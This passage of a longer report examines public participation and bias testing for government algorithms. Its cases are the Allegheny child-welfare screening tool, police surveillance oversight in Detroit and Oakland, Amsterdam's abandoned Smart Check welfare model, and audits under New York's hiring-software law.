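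The participants already supported the charity and had time for a year of sessions. Eight of the original 23 dropped out, and all but one of the participants were white. The people who eat the food took no part. The researchers reasoned that recipients knew little about how deliveries worked, and the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at pantries and shelters represented their interests.

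For the participants, this was close to what Arnstein called partnership. They could change the priorities, though the charity had already decided to have an algorithm. Lee and colleagues planned to deploy the system next and to involve the people who receive the food.

### Consultation over a child-welfare tool

The child-welfare agency in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, adopted a far more contentious algorithm in August 2016. When someone reports that a child may be neglected, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives the family a score from 1 to 20 based on the predicted chance that, if the county investigates, a court will remove a child from the home within two years. The tool uses birth records and data from child protection, the courts, the jail and other county systems, but not race. Employees called screeners decide whether to investigate. But if the score is above 17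 and a child is 16 or younger, the county investigates unless a supervisor agrees not to.

The county says it sought the community's views at meetings, six of them specifically about this project. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, checked that account against the public record. The external participants listed in the county's process evaluation were professionals and organisations, including service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Families whose data the tool uses do not appear as participants in any of the documents Pandey and Saxena examined.

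A parent may have attended a meeting without being mentioned in the documents, but nobody can trace a parent's objection through the record to a decision. At the meetings, people discussed whether the tool would collect new data about families, and presenters replied that it used only data the county already owned. The county had already invited bids for predictive tools in 2014, so a parent who opposed scoring families at all would have come too late.

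Toi Āria's *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* describes workshops in the United States in 2018 with 83 people, including families, child-welfare employees and service providers. Auckland University of Technology, which had led development of the Allegheny tool, was a partner in the research. Participants were uneasy about algorithms largely because they distrusted the existing system, and the researchers suggested more openness and better communication. According to *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), families and workers in such research have also seen considerable benefit in some proposed uses.

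Participants were more critical when researchers asked whether agencies should use such tools at all. In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) put that question to 35 people, mostly child-welfare workers and parents whom agencies had investigated. Most opposed the current models, which they thought would worsen existing problems. They suggested using data to evaluate the agency and its workers, to tell teachers and other professionals when not to report a family, or to direct help to families before anything went wrong. Some of their other suggestions needed little or no technology.

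Most of these participants lived in New York or California, and the researchers recruited 13 people through a contact at an organisation for affected parents, a method that may have attracted critics. The workshops therefore can't establish what most families think, but they do show that the range of answers depends on the question. People who are allowed to comment only on a tool's design have no obvious place to say that the county should spend the money on housing.

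### Whether the workers or the tool narrowed the racial gap

Allegheny's screeners had little power over the tool's design but could often overrule its scores. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) concluded that these overrides made the results more equal. The county then told the researchers that their data contained errors and sent a new file. The figures below come from their reanalysis, *Extended Analysis* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

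| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The main finding held after the correction, but the accuracy comparison changed. In the first analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than screeners using it, but in the corrected analysis it was 2 points less accurate. The researchers concluded they could no longer say which was better.

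Most screeners had not set out to reduce the gap, according to a summary of the study by the research group GroupLens (2022). They looked at the whole situation and discounted old records that seemed irrelevant. One said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) object that the comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work without people. They used 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 to compare decisions before and after the county introduced it. Before the tool, screeners were about 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only White children. That gap fell by 3.3 points afterwards, mainly among reports with high scores. The gap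 in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, or about half.

The two findings are compatible. Screeners using the tool may have treated Black and White families more equally than the tool alone would have, and also more equally than screeners did before they had it. Another weakness of the hypothetical comparison is that letting the tool decide would have meant investigating more children of both races. The comparison shows what might happen if the county removed the screeners' discretion, but not whether the tool made treatment less equal.

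The 2026 study is better evidence on that second question, but two of its three authors helped to build the tool. Its result on investigations also holds only if nothing else changed the treatment of one race at about the same time. The authors know of no such change in the county's procedures, but a summary of a county-commissioned evaluation, Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023), credits the tool together with "surrounding policy and practice changes". The result on removals is more secure because the researchers could also compare these reports with allegations of abuse, which the county had to investigate with or without the tool.

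Two other studies are reassuring about how workers use scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found no sign that Allegheny's screeners followed the tool differently by race in a way that would compound past injustice. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment at another agency, where giving workers a risk score reduced racial differences in investigations of low-risk children. But only 4% of the children that agency dealt with were Black, so the result may not carry over to Allegheny.

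A smaller racial gap doesn't resolve the objections of parents who oppose the whole approach. The tool has more records to use on families that have often asked the government for help, so poor families could have a legitimate complaint even if the county investigated Black and White families at identical rates.

Allegheny County has revised its screening tool several times, and its web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool as in use. The Associated Press reported that several people had filed civil rights complaints about the tool and that Justice Department lawyers had encouraged formal complaints (WESA, 2023). In April 2026, NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group critical of the tool, reported that a federal judge had refused to dismiss a lawsuit by a disabled couple who say the county took their child because of their disabilities. The defendants are all people, but the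 group expects the algorithm to be "on trial" as well if the case does not settle.

### Police technology in Detroit and Oakland

Pandey and Saxena also examined two cities where residents campaigned over police surveillance. In 2017 Detroit's police signed a contract for facial recognition without public input or the city council's approval. Residents could comment only later, at council hearings. In September 2020 the activist Tawana Petty told the council that the technology was racially biased and that mostly White cities were banning it while Detroit used it on Black residents. A councilman replied that victims of crime wanted every available tool, and the council renewed the contract.

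In 2021, after years of campaigning, Detroit passed an ordinance that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police deploy new surveillance technology. The ordinance contains an exception for emergencies, which the police define. Petty warned that the police could use this exception repeatedly to avoid the rule.

Oakland's residents can argue against a system earlier in the process, while the city can still reject it. After a campaign against a surveillance centre at the port, the city set up a Privacy Advisory Commission of nine residents in 2016. Under a later ordinance, the council must consider the commission's recommendation and find that a technology's benefits outweigh its costs before the city can acquire it.

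Pandey and Saxena regard Oakland as a partial success, and it clearly is one compared with Detroit's original contract. But the council makes the final decision, so the commission's role counts only as placation by Arnstein's definition. Its members are volunteers with no full-time staff to obtain information from city departments. A 2021 lawsuit alleged that the police and the City Attorney's office had broken the ordinance by not providing documents the commission had requested. The case study does not measure whether the commission's reviews made policing less biased.

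### An agreement before anyone builds the system

In 2023, Curto and Comim proposed the Stakeholder Agreement on Fairness, a process for settling what fairness means before development begins. It would give participants more power than any of these projects did, because they could stop the system altogether. If they let it go ahead, the developers would look for bias at each stage and go back to the participants as the work progressed.

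This remains a proposal, and none of the projects above followed the process.

The rule for handling disagreement could matter more than the meetings, so a test would have to show what happens when people can't agree. If Allegheny County had needed consent from both its managers and the parents it investigates, a deadlock would have meant no tool, and screeners would have kept deciding alone, with a racial gap of 11 points by Rittenhouse's count. If the tool had already been running, the same deadlock might have left it in place.

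### Objections to participation

Mona Sloane and colleagues warned against "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses meetings to make a decision look legitimate. Pandey and Saxena think official records encourage this. A city can easily count meetings or list comments about data security, but it has no category for the view that the system should not exist. Detroit's hearings support the concern. An organisation could reduce the problem by consulting people before it signs a contract and publishing each objection with the organisation's reply.

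Pandey and Saxena doubt that better records would be enough, because officials would still choose the categories. But their theory is hard to refute. Detroit ignored residents, which they count as evidence for the theory. Oakland gave residents a formal role, and they conclude that the problem had moved elsewhere. It is more useful to check whether a particular objection changed a particular decision.

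Participation also takes work, and people rarely get paid for it. Petty described herself as "beyond exhausted" after years of campaigning. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultations without visible results can cause "participation fatigue". The researchers paid 412 Food Rescue's participants $10 an hour. Money alone would not have solved Oakland's problem, because its commissioners also needed staff and documents.

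Spokespeople may not represent the people they speak for. Pantry staff spoke for people who need food, and service providers spoke for investigated families. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), researchers who mapped how one municipal system worked invited city staff, ombudsmen and civil society groups because they understood both algorithms and their effects on citizens. This is a sensible way to find faults, since a group doesn't need to be representative to notice them. One well-informed ombudsman can point out a mistake that many residents would miss. But when participants vote on whose needs come first, as they did at the food charity, the people with those needs should have votes of their own.

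The most common complaint is that participants have no power. *Power to the People?* (Birhane et al., 2022) and *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado et al., 2023) both found that projects described as participatory differ widely. According to Pandey and Saxena, Delgado and colleagues reviewed more than 80 papers and found that most of the projects only consulted people. Even a formal body may have little influence. Amsterdam, for example, tested a welfare-fraud model even though its Participation Council of welfare recipients had opposed it.

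A county has a legal duty to protect children and may not be free to hand its decisions to the people it investigates. Consulting people without giving them a vote can still be useful, as it was for the charity's employees, who learned that they had misjudged their own volunteers. But neither point justifies describing consultation as shared control.

People have sometimes had more influence when their power came from outside the organisation and they didn't have to wait for an invitation. In the Scandinavian projects that began participatory design, trade unions backed the workers. Stapleton and colleagues recount how parents and teachers in St. Paul, Minnesota, organised to block an algorithm meant to identify children at risk of entering the juvenile justice system. Birhane and colleagues describe Turkopticon, which lets people doing small online jobs on Amazon Mechanical Turk rate the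 employers who rate them.

### What the law could require

Legislators could give affected people a dependable source of outside power. In *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* (2025), the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Gianclaudio Malgieri describe a shift in American and European law towards involving affected groups, and catalogue the forms this involvement takes or could take. They argue that the law should treat these people as rights holders, not merely as stakeholders whose views an organisation might find useful. They propose several versions of a group right to contest an AI system, and ways for people to exercise their existing individual rights together.

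This would go well beyond duties like the one in European data protection law, which requires organisations to seek people's views "where appropriate". For example, a patients' organisation with a right to contest the care algorithm might have obtained the comparison between patients that exposed the algorithm's bias.

If a group could use such a right only after a system launched, its members would be in the same position as Detroit's residents, who were arguing against a system the police already had. Even if the group could use the right before launch, a broad exception for emergencies could make it easy to avoid. Legislators would also have to decide who may speak for a group whose members disagree, and who pays for the lawyers and statisticians.

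## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare algorithm

Amsterdam asked welfare recipients for advice before it tried out an algorithm on welfare applicants, but it did not have to follow that advice. The project, Smart Check, is the best documented attempt to follow the steps experts usually recommend for avoiding bias. From 2019, the city consulted specialists and the people affected, chose a type of model that staff could inspect, tested it for bias and corrected it. It also let journalists examine several versions of the model and its results on real applicants. The city abandoned the system in November 2023.

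### The scandals that came before

A similar system used by the Dutch national government had already done serious harm. *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) recounts how the public learned in 2019 that the government was using an algorithm to create risk profiles of people who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families into debt and pushed some into poverty. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

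Rotterdam used a model to rank welfare recipients for investigation. In answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of parliament, ministers relayed the city's explanation that the algorithm only estimated the risk of fraud and did not detect it. This is true of any such model, but a high estimate could still lead to an investigation. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, found in 2023 that the model was biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch. According to its later summary, *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the inputs included clothing and fluency in Dutch. Rotterdam told the reporters that it had never tested for such bias. The city suspended the system.

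Amsterdam had also used a crude scorecard that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and sex as risk factors for fraud. City officials wanted to show they had learned from all this.

### What the model was for

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the person's home unannounced. The applicant may wait longer for money as a result. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser who used to be a fraud investigator, told reporters that in those cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

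Smart Check was meant to take over caseworkers' initial sorting of welfare applications. The city hoped it would refer fewer people for investigation and that a larger share of them would have serious errors in their applications. One internal document projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

The model used 15 inputs, including a person's assets, any earlier applications for benefits and the number of addresses on file. It left out sex, nationality and age, and the developers also tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that mostly adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised a score. Anyone who scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

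The model's weak point was its training data, which came from about 3,400 past investigations labeled by whether the case had been worth investigating. The city admitted that this label was partly a matter of opinion, so label bias was a risk. The data also left out applicants whom nobody had investigated. More than half of the training cases were labeled worth investigating, whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients.

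### Who approved and who objected

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the government's public Algorithm Register, also lists a privacy assessment and a human rights assessment.

The city consulted welfare recipients through the Participation Council, an advisory committee of up to 15 people that included recipients and representatives of interest groups. City staff presented the plan to the council in the autumn of 2021, and two more meetings followed. The members objected to the use of age because they thought it discriminatory to treat a person's year of birth as a sign of fraud. The city removed age and reduced the number of inputs, but neither the city nor the reporters measured how these changes affected the model's bias.

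In March 2022 the Council advised the city to stop, writing that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It estimated that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so it thought that processing everybody's personal data to find them was disproportionate. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the Council also complained that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without enough openness or democratic control. The Council had no power to block the project, a position Arnstein would have called placation, and the city continued.

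Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that any version would have satisfied the whole Council. He told the reporters that there was "too much emotion in that group" and that its members feared another scandal. He may be right that they would never have agreed, but the objection about proportionality does not depend on emotion, and a better model would not have resolved it.

Hans de Zwart, a former director of a digital rights group who advised the city informally, warned in a letter that correcting the model's bias against migrants as a whole would not guarantee fair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect. The city later supplied results for eight characteristics separately but not for combinations of them, so the results could not show whether these biases existed.

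Amsterdam's elected city council heard about Smart Check in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the live pilot. Council member Elisabeth IJmker said the council was "being informed" instead of getting a vote.

### One model measured four ways

The city first ran the model in May 2022, on applications from the previous year. Experts re-examined the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

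The team then also checked its own caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Without that comparison, the city might have assumed that the human process was neutral.

Lighthouse Reports published the first model's results for people with and without Dutch nationality.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
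|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The last three rows show the same mistakes divided by different totals. Of every 1,000 Dutch people, the model flagged 346, and 137 of those flags were wrong. Dividing 137 by the 346 flags gives 39.6%. Dividing it by all 1,000 people gives 13.7%, which the city called the false positive share. Of the 1,000, 530 had nothing worth investigating, and dividing 137 by 530 gives the false positive rate of 25.9%. Of every 1,000 non-Dutch people, the model flagged 530, 177 of them wrongly, and 403 had nothing worth investigating.

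Non-Dutch people did worse on three of the four measures. But flags on Dutch people were more likely to be wrong, so the model would have seemed biased against the Dutch to anyone who judged it by the reliability of its flags. The measures disagreed, as they did for COMPAS, because the two groups in the data had different shares of people labelled "worth investigating". The figures imply that these shares were 47% for Dutch people and 60% for non-Dutch people. Shares that high fit the training data rather than ordinary applicants. Investigators had supplied the labels, so their own bias may explain some of the difference.

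### Why the city chose false positive share

Amsterdam decided to equalise the false positive share across groups. Officials reasoned that the main harm came from investigating people without cause, and they wanted each group to bear the same amount of it. They chose not to use the reliability of flags as the standard because they thought it measured the model's efficiency and not its effect on vulnerable groups.

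That reasoning is sensible for a system that imposes a burden, but the figures above show a drawback of the measure. Suppose the city had lowered the non-Dutch share to the Dutch level, so that the model wrongly flagged 137 of every 1,000 people in each group. Those 137 would come from 403 blameless non-Dutch people but from 530 blameless Dutch people. Although the two groups would carry equal burdens, a blameless non-Dutch applicant would still run a 34% risk of a flag, compared with 26% for a blameless Dutch applicant. If the aim is to protect blameless applicants, the false positive rate is the better measure.

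The published accounts contain no evidence that the city asked welfare recipients which of these they preferred. IJmker later said that questions such as "What is bias?" involve politics and ethics, and that nobody can answer them by ticking a box.

### The correction and a mistaken lesson from it

To remove the bias against migrants, the team reweighted the training data, giving less weight to non-Western people whose cases had been worth investigating and more to Western people in the same position.

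The method worked on the stored data. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and Dutch and non-Dutch nationals were equally likely to be wrongly flagged. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. De Koning joined the team around this time and took the results as permission to continue.

Lighthouse Reports found that another gap, in the reliability of flags between Dutch and non-Dutch people, had widened substantially. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and that gap widened too. The city had not noticed the gap for parents because its analysis did not look at whether applicants had children.

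The reporters conclude that reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another". This claim goes further than the impossibility theorems, which rule out exact equality on several measures at once but not progress on all of them.

The first model's figures alone show this. Suppose someone cancelled a random 22.5% of the flags on non-Dutch people.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch, first model | Non-Dutch, after cancelling flags |
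|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | 41.1% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 34.0% |

The false positive share is now equal. The gaps in flags and in false positive rates have shrunk by more than half, and the reliability of flags has not changed, because a random cut removes right and wrong flags in proportion. No gap in the table has widened. This would be a poor policy, since it uses nationality to decide whom to investigate and misses cases that the model had found, but it shows that "always" is wrong. Likewise, the worse result for parents was a side effect of the city's particular correction, and the city could have looked for a different one if it had checked.

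A team that believes no correction can narrow several gaps at once has no reason to look for one. The same belief gives a city an excuse for whatever gaps remain.

### What happened in the live pilot

In 2023 the corrected model scored nearly 1,600 welfare applications, and the applicants could be investigated as a result. The Algorithm Register gives the dates as April to July, Openresearch.amsterdam as April to August, and Lighthouse Reports as June to August. An April start seems most likely because the first two sources are the city's own.

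They also disagree on the more important question of whether the model replaced the caseworkers' screening. According to the Pulitzer Center story, a human reviewed each application at the same time as the model. According to Lighthouse Reports' account of its methods, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The procedure described in the register helps explain the difference. The model first labelled every application. An enforcement employee then checked the flagged ones, while ordinary benefits staff handled the rest and could still pass one on if something looked wrong. People therefore looked at applications only after the model had sorted them. Because no caseworker screened the same applications independently, any comparison with the human process relied on earlier figures.

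The model was meant to reduce the number of investigations but increased it, and its flags were justified about as often as the caseworkers' had been. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch nationals.

Investigations may have increased because the threshold was too low. The model had learned from data in which most people were worth investigating. If only 70 of 1,000 ordinary applicants were worth investigating, and the model made mistakes at the rates the table shows for Dutch people, it would correctly flag 31 people and wrongly flag 240. The real figures were probably less extreme, since ordinary applications should be easier to clear than ones that had already made a caseworker suspicious. Lighthouse Reports thinks raising the threshold could easily have fixed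 this part of the problem.

The reversed bias is harder to explain. It resembles the caseworkers' pattern, and both may have the same source. A flag counts as wrong only if an investigator clears the applicant. If investigators gave women and Dutch people the benefit of the doubt more often, more flags on these groups would count as mistakes, whether the algorithm or a caseworker had raised them. But this cannot be the full explanation, because in the first test the people who checked the flags had cleared relatively more migrants.

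Chance may also have contributed to the 22% gap between men and women, for which Lighthouse Reports does not give a significance test. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, the gap would be about 22%, but the test statistic would be 1.4, well below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. With twice as many wrong flags in each group, it would be just above the threshold.

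This helps explain why the city's final evaluation called the analysis of bias inconclusive. According to Openresearch.amsterdam's summary, the evaluation also concluded that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. That is hard to reconcile with the reporters' findings. If investigations increase and the share that finds something stays the same, the number of people investigated without anything being found must also rise. The reporters' account is more convincing on this point because they published the underlying counts.

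Those counts also have limits. European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports wrote the tests, and city staff ran them and returned only totals. The staff could not exactly reproduce the original split between training and test data, and some results differed from the city's published bias report by more than rounding could explain. The reporters saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers. The arrangement is worth copying as a way to audit a system without exposing people's records.

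### The end of the project

De Koning and others on the team wanted about another year to refine the model. In early November 2023, de Zwart recommended ending the project because the city had not shown that the algorithm was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Later that month, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop. He later said it would have been very hard for him to defend a pilot that showed the algorithm to be heavily biased. Council members endorsed his decision the following April. One Lighthouse Reports page dates the end of the project to autumn 2024, but Lighthouse's own methodology and the other sources give November 2023.

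The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on staff and development and €35,000 on Deloitte.

### Whether the process worked

A defender of the city can point out that it found the problem and acted on it. The city tested the model where mistakes could not hurt anyone before using it on live cases, set conditions for continuing, and kept to them. The Smart Check pilot lasted a few months, while the accusations in the childcare scandal went on for six years.

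This argument is good, but it slightly overstates how well the process worked. The corrected model passed the bias test on stored data, then failed on live applications, when applicants were already facing real investigations. The city could have avoided this with one more harmless trial, in which the model scored new applications in secret while caseworkers decided as usual. It would also have provided the independent comparison that the pilot lacked.

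The Participation Council's members see the matter differently. Anke van der Vliet, who has campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, said the danger of a discriminatory computer was "precisely one of the reasons" for opposing the pilot. The city worked on the project for another 20 months after the Council told it to stop. Openresearch.amsterdam maintains that citizens played a crucial role, because their advice changed the inputs and politicians later raised similar concerns. But the alderman stopped the project because he could not rule out discrimination, not because the Council had asked him to. If the pilot had found no bias, the city would very likely have continued, even though the Council's objection about proportionality would have been just as strong.

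The process did fail in one respect, because it gave the people affected a way to improve the model but no way to get a decision on whether the city should have one. Officials were entitled to disagree with the Council, but elected politicians should have voted on a question about fundamental rights before development began. Instead, they first heard of the project when it was ready for its pilot. Whether public authorities should use such models is still disputed. According to *Amnesty International* (van Trigt, 2026), an article for a Dutch magazine on local government, the human rights organisation wants risk profiling by public authorities banned, and wants authorities to stop using it now without waiting for a ban.

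Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, is troubled that stopping the pilot was, in his words, "a decision to go back to the analog process". The city's own analysis had found that process biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold algorithms to a higher standard than caseworkers, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) had reported that when another agency switched off an algorithm, its staff had more to do by hand and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

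Berkers is right that ending the pilot did nothing about human bias, but that alone did not justify keeping the model. In the pilot, Smart Check was biased in the same direction as the caseworkers, was no better at finding errors, and sent more people to investigators. Returning to the old system did applicants no harm that anyone has measured. Van der Vliet knew that system was flawed, and the Council had always said that it was discriminatory too.

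Some of the critics' strongest complaints were about how else the city could have used the money and effort. IJmker wondered about hiring people to talk to residents in person. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

### What the city has done since

Amsterdam's city council decided on 24 January 2024 to abolish the Participation Council (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The official notice cites an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly, and it does not mention Smart Check. Until a new system was ready, the city would consult organisations that represent welfare recipients. Recipients therefore lost the body that had given them a formal, though weak, channel of their own.

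Amsterdam's audit office had found that the city's framework for managing algorithms dealt adequately with 49 of 61 relevant risks. The city executive promised stricter rules in its reply, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023). It would specify who must carry out which analysis of bias and when, and high-risk algorithms would in future need the executive's own approval. It also promised to discuss with the city council how far the city could exclude bias and what trade-offs that involved. These promises address two of Smart Check's weaknesses, but they were not lessons drawn from its failure, since the letter is dated six weeks before the project ended.

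The city last edited Smart Check's entry in the Algorithm Register in September 2025. The entry marks the system as out of use, but still lists as advantages that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff do. It omits the pilot's findings to the contrary.

In March 2025 Bodaar ruled out any further use of AI to assess people applying for welfare: "Niente, zero, nada." The city does use algorithms to help residents. The Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool* describes one that has, since July 2025, picked out requests that qualify for relief from local taxes, with an employee making the final decision. Algorithms meant to help people can still carry risks. Since 2022 the national benefits service has used one to find parents who may need help to avoid large repayments of childcare benefit. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt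 nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports that government auditors warned in 2025 that staff who look for fraud could read the notes from conversations with these parents. In December 2026 the service was still using the algorithm and had not put it in the public register.

Amsterdam has also changed what it treats as fraud. Under national law, any failure to report relevant information counts. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit Beleidsregels Handhaving, Participatiewet, IOAW, IOAZ en Bbz 2021* (2024) narrows the city's definition to deliberate breaches by people who intend to misuse their benefit. This change may help people who make mistakes on a form more than any adjustment to a model would.

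Progress on the caseworkers' own bias has been slow. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter drafted for the city council in 2024, says that a second person checks every decision on an application and that staff can take training on dealing with differences. Complaints give little indication of how common bias is. The welfare department received 301 complaints about how staff treated people between 2021 and 2023, and since 2020 only four complaints had the word "discrimination" in their description.

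The letter's most useful proposal is a trial that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks show how common errors are in each group. If they found errors equally often among women and men, but suspicion-based checks found errors less often among women, the city would have good evidence that staff were suspecting women too readily. The city had also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

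## What happened where the law requires bias checks

Amsterdam chose to test Smart Check for bias because its officials wanted to avoid another scandal. In New York City, a law enforced since July 2023 requires a yearly independent audit of certain hiring software that employers use. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. Researchers and state auditors have since checked what employers and the city did under the law, so New York offers better evidence than most places of what a legal duty to look for bias can achieve.

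### What New York requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to help employers decide whom to hire or promote. It applies only to jobs based at an office in the city at least part of the time. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Its guidance for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), counts screening applicants as a decision, but not searching a bank of résumés for people to invite to apply.

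Employers and employment agencies, not vendors, are responsible for having the tool audited, although most employers rent their software and cannot see how it works. A vendor may arrange an audit and share it with clients. The city does not approve auditors, but an auditor must not work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool.

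For a tool that accepts or rejects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and by the two combined. Many tools only give scores. For those, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants, calculates the share of each group that scored above it, and compares the shares in the same way.

Scoring above the median is a poor guide to who gets an interview. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and 500 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers and 140 are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.43. An auditor could follow the rules exactly without reporting the second ratio.

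The employer must post a summary of the results on its website, including the source of the data and the number of people whose race or sex is unknown. It must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses the tool. The notice must explain how to request an accommodation under other laws, such as one for a disability, but most applicants have no right to a human reviewer instead. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, overstates this provision by calling it a right to "opt out".

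Local Law 144 also does not require a good result. It allows an employer whose audit shows an impact ratio of 0.3 to publish that ratio and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

### How employers decide whether they are covered

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under DCWP's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

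Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties. An employer needs an audit if it gives the software's score half the weight in its decision and experience and a written test a quarter each, but not if it gives all three equal weight. Applicants cannot see these weights, and employers judge for themselves whether they need an audit, though they may not know. A recruiter who reads only the top 50 of 2,000 ranked applications may think of the ranking as one factor among several, even though it was the only factor for the other 1,950 applicants.

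Fisher Phillips, another law firm, calls this a loophole and describes bills in the state legislature that would close it. The bills would also let applicants sue employers, developers and vendors, a right Local Law 144 does not give them.

### The search for audits

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to look for audits and notices as a job seeker might. Most of the 391 employers sampled had hired the university's recent graduates. Each student spent up to 30 minutes on an employer, searching its website and its pages on two job sites.

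| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| With no such jobs at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents in a form that seemed to meet the requirements. The study does not show, however, that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, because an employer that posted no audit might not use such software, or might have decided that its software falls outside the definition. It might also never have heard of the law, be waiting for an auditor, or have an audit that it prefers to hide. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because nobody outside the company can tell whether the missing audit is lawful.

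Consumer Reports, the magazine publisher that partnered with the researchers, wrote to employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two supplied audits that the students had missed. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York, because of the law.

The counts are somewhat low because the law had been in force for only four months and the students, who did not submit applications, could not see notices that employers sent by email. But the counts fairly reflect how little an applicant could find. On unsuccessful searches, students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit. One employer posted an audit with a long statement saying it believed the law did not cover its tool.

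A longer search also found few audits. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) looked for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. After hundreds of hours, they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had published one. More than 98% of these companies use software to manage applications, according to an industry count cited in the paper. Some of that software only stores and sorts documents, so the share of companies that needed an audit is lower than 98%, but it is very likely higher than 2%.

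### What the audits contain

The two studies' results seem to conflict. Wright and colleagues collected 386 impact ratios and found only nine below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits.

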